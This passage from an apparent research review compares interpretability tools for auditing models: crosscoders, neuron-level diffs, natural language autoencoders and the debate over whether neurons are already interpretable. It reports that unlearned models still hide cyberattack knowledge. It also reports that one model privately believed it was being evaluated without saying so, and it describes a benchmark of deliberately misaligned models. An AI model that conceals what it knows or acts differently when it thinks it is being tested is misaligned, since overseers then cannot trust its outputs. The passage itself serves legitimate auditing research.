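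The approach avoids several of the crosscoder's problems. Shared features can't crowd out exclusive ones, because the model fixes the list of neurons. No training penalty shrinks a faint feature to zero. Because the search starts from the weights, it can in principle find a change whose trigger is missing from the text, although someone still has to work out what the changed neuron does.

Fine-tuning adds no neurons, so none is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The auditor learns how much each neuron changed, but doesn't get a list of new features. One of Shone and Dunlap's case studies is titled "finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining". If that holds widely, much of what fine-tuning does is put old features to new purposes, a kind of change that a crosscoder handles badly.

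Their other case study concerned unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. The models' scores had fallen towards the level of guessing on the standard test, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a news report on the study. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right.

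That figure comes from the models' output probabilities, so it isn't evidence that neurons detect hidden knowledge better than output tests do. Examining the neurons helped explain how the knowledge stayed hidden. With the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text but stayed weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the models' choice of answer. In some of the models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

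An auditor who used a crosscoder on such a pair and read only the exclusive latents could easily misjudge it. The noise might appear as a latent exclusive to the new model, but the dangerous knowledge, which is the worrying part, is in both models, so its latents would be shared. Infobae reports that with some other unlearning methods, the models seem to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. A crosscoder on a middle layer could miss the suppression entirely.

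### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that replaces the latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it.
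2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

A description has to contain information about the activation because the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation, relies on it. But training doesn't reward the description for being true or easy to understand. The verbaliser could include an invented detail as long as the reconstruction is good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked their main case studies with independent methods.

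The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used NLAs. Their descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. NLAs were also tested on a benchmark in which an AI agent has to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with an NLA did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. Unlike NLAs, cross-architecture crosscoders don't yet have a track record on a frontier model.

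The benchmark measures whether an agent can find a planted problem in one model, while a diff is supposed to list how two models differ. An NLA needs no reference model, so it can reveal a flaw that all models share, which a diff would not list. But an NLA describes one activation at a time, so 100 million tokens would yield 100 million descriptions, and an auditor has to choose which to read. A diff narrows that choice by pointing to particular latents and the passages that activate them. An auditor could then read NLA descriptions of both models on those passages, though each model would need its own NLA.

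A crosscoder can also be much smaller than an NLA. A standard crosscoder with 131,072 latents for two models of width 4,096 has about 2.1 billion weights. An NLA for one model of 8 billion parameters starts with two copies of that model, which together have 16 billion parameters.

### The dispute over dictionaries

All crosscoders rest on the assumption that single neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted directly, so researchers have to learn a dictionary first. Researchers at Goodfire have challenged this. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread. He reports a preliminary audit of "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range, in Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent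 are not yet understood.

He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew outwards from one concept. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its expert layers, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Crosscoder researchers often use the same lenient comparison. The small rise in loss is also an average, so, like variance explained, it is weak evidence about rare behaviours.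 Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Work at Anthropic suggests something similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the word "John".

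Others think Goodfire's conclusion goes too far. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the BatchTopK paper, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The improvement since 2023 is also hard to measure. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable that year, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent.

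A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the earlier project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have one main meaning. That would still leave about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons without one.

Nanda's other objection matters more to an auditor. He doubts that anyone can guarantee they fully understand what a neuron does, and suggests that a harmless-looking neuron could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another. Crosscoders have the same weakness. If both models have two features but only the new model combines them, each latent looks shared and the diff doesn't reveal the new combination.

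If Goodfire is right, an auditor could often compare a base model with its fine-tune without a dictionary, since each neuron already has a counterpart in the other model. Goodfire's claim is about neurons inside the MLPs, so it doesn't cover the residual stream, where many crosscoders are trained.

An auditor would still need a procedure for matching neurons between models with different architectures, because neuron 2,760 in one model is unrelated to neuron 2,760 in another. Suppose Llama has one neuron for "John", while another model has one neuron that adds "John" in passages about software and a second that adds it in passages about the Bible. Llama's neuron has two counterparts if the auditor matches neurons by what they add, but no exact counterpart if the auditor matches them by the passages that activate them. Under a strict version of the second rule, the auditor would report Llama's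 neuron as unique to Llama. The auditor would have cleaner units to compare, but could still miss real differences and report false ones.
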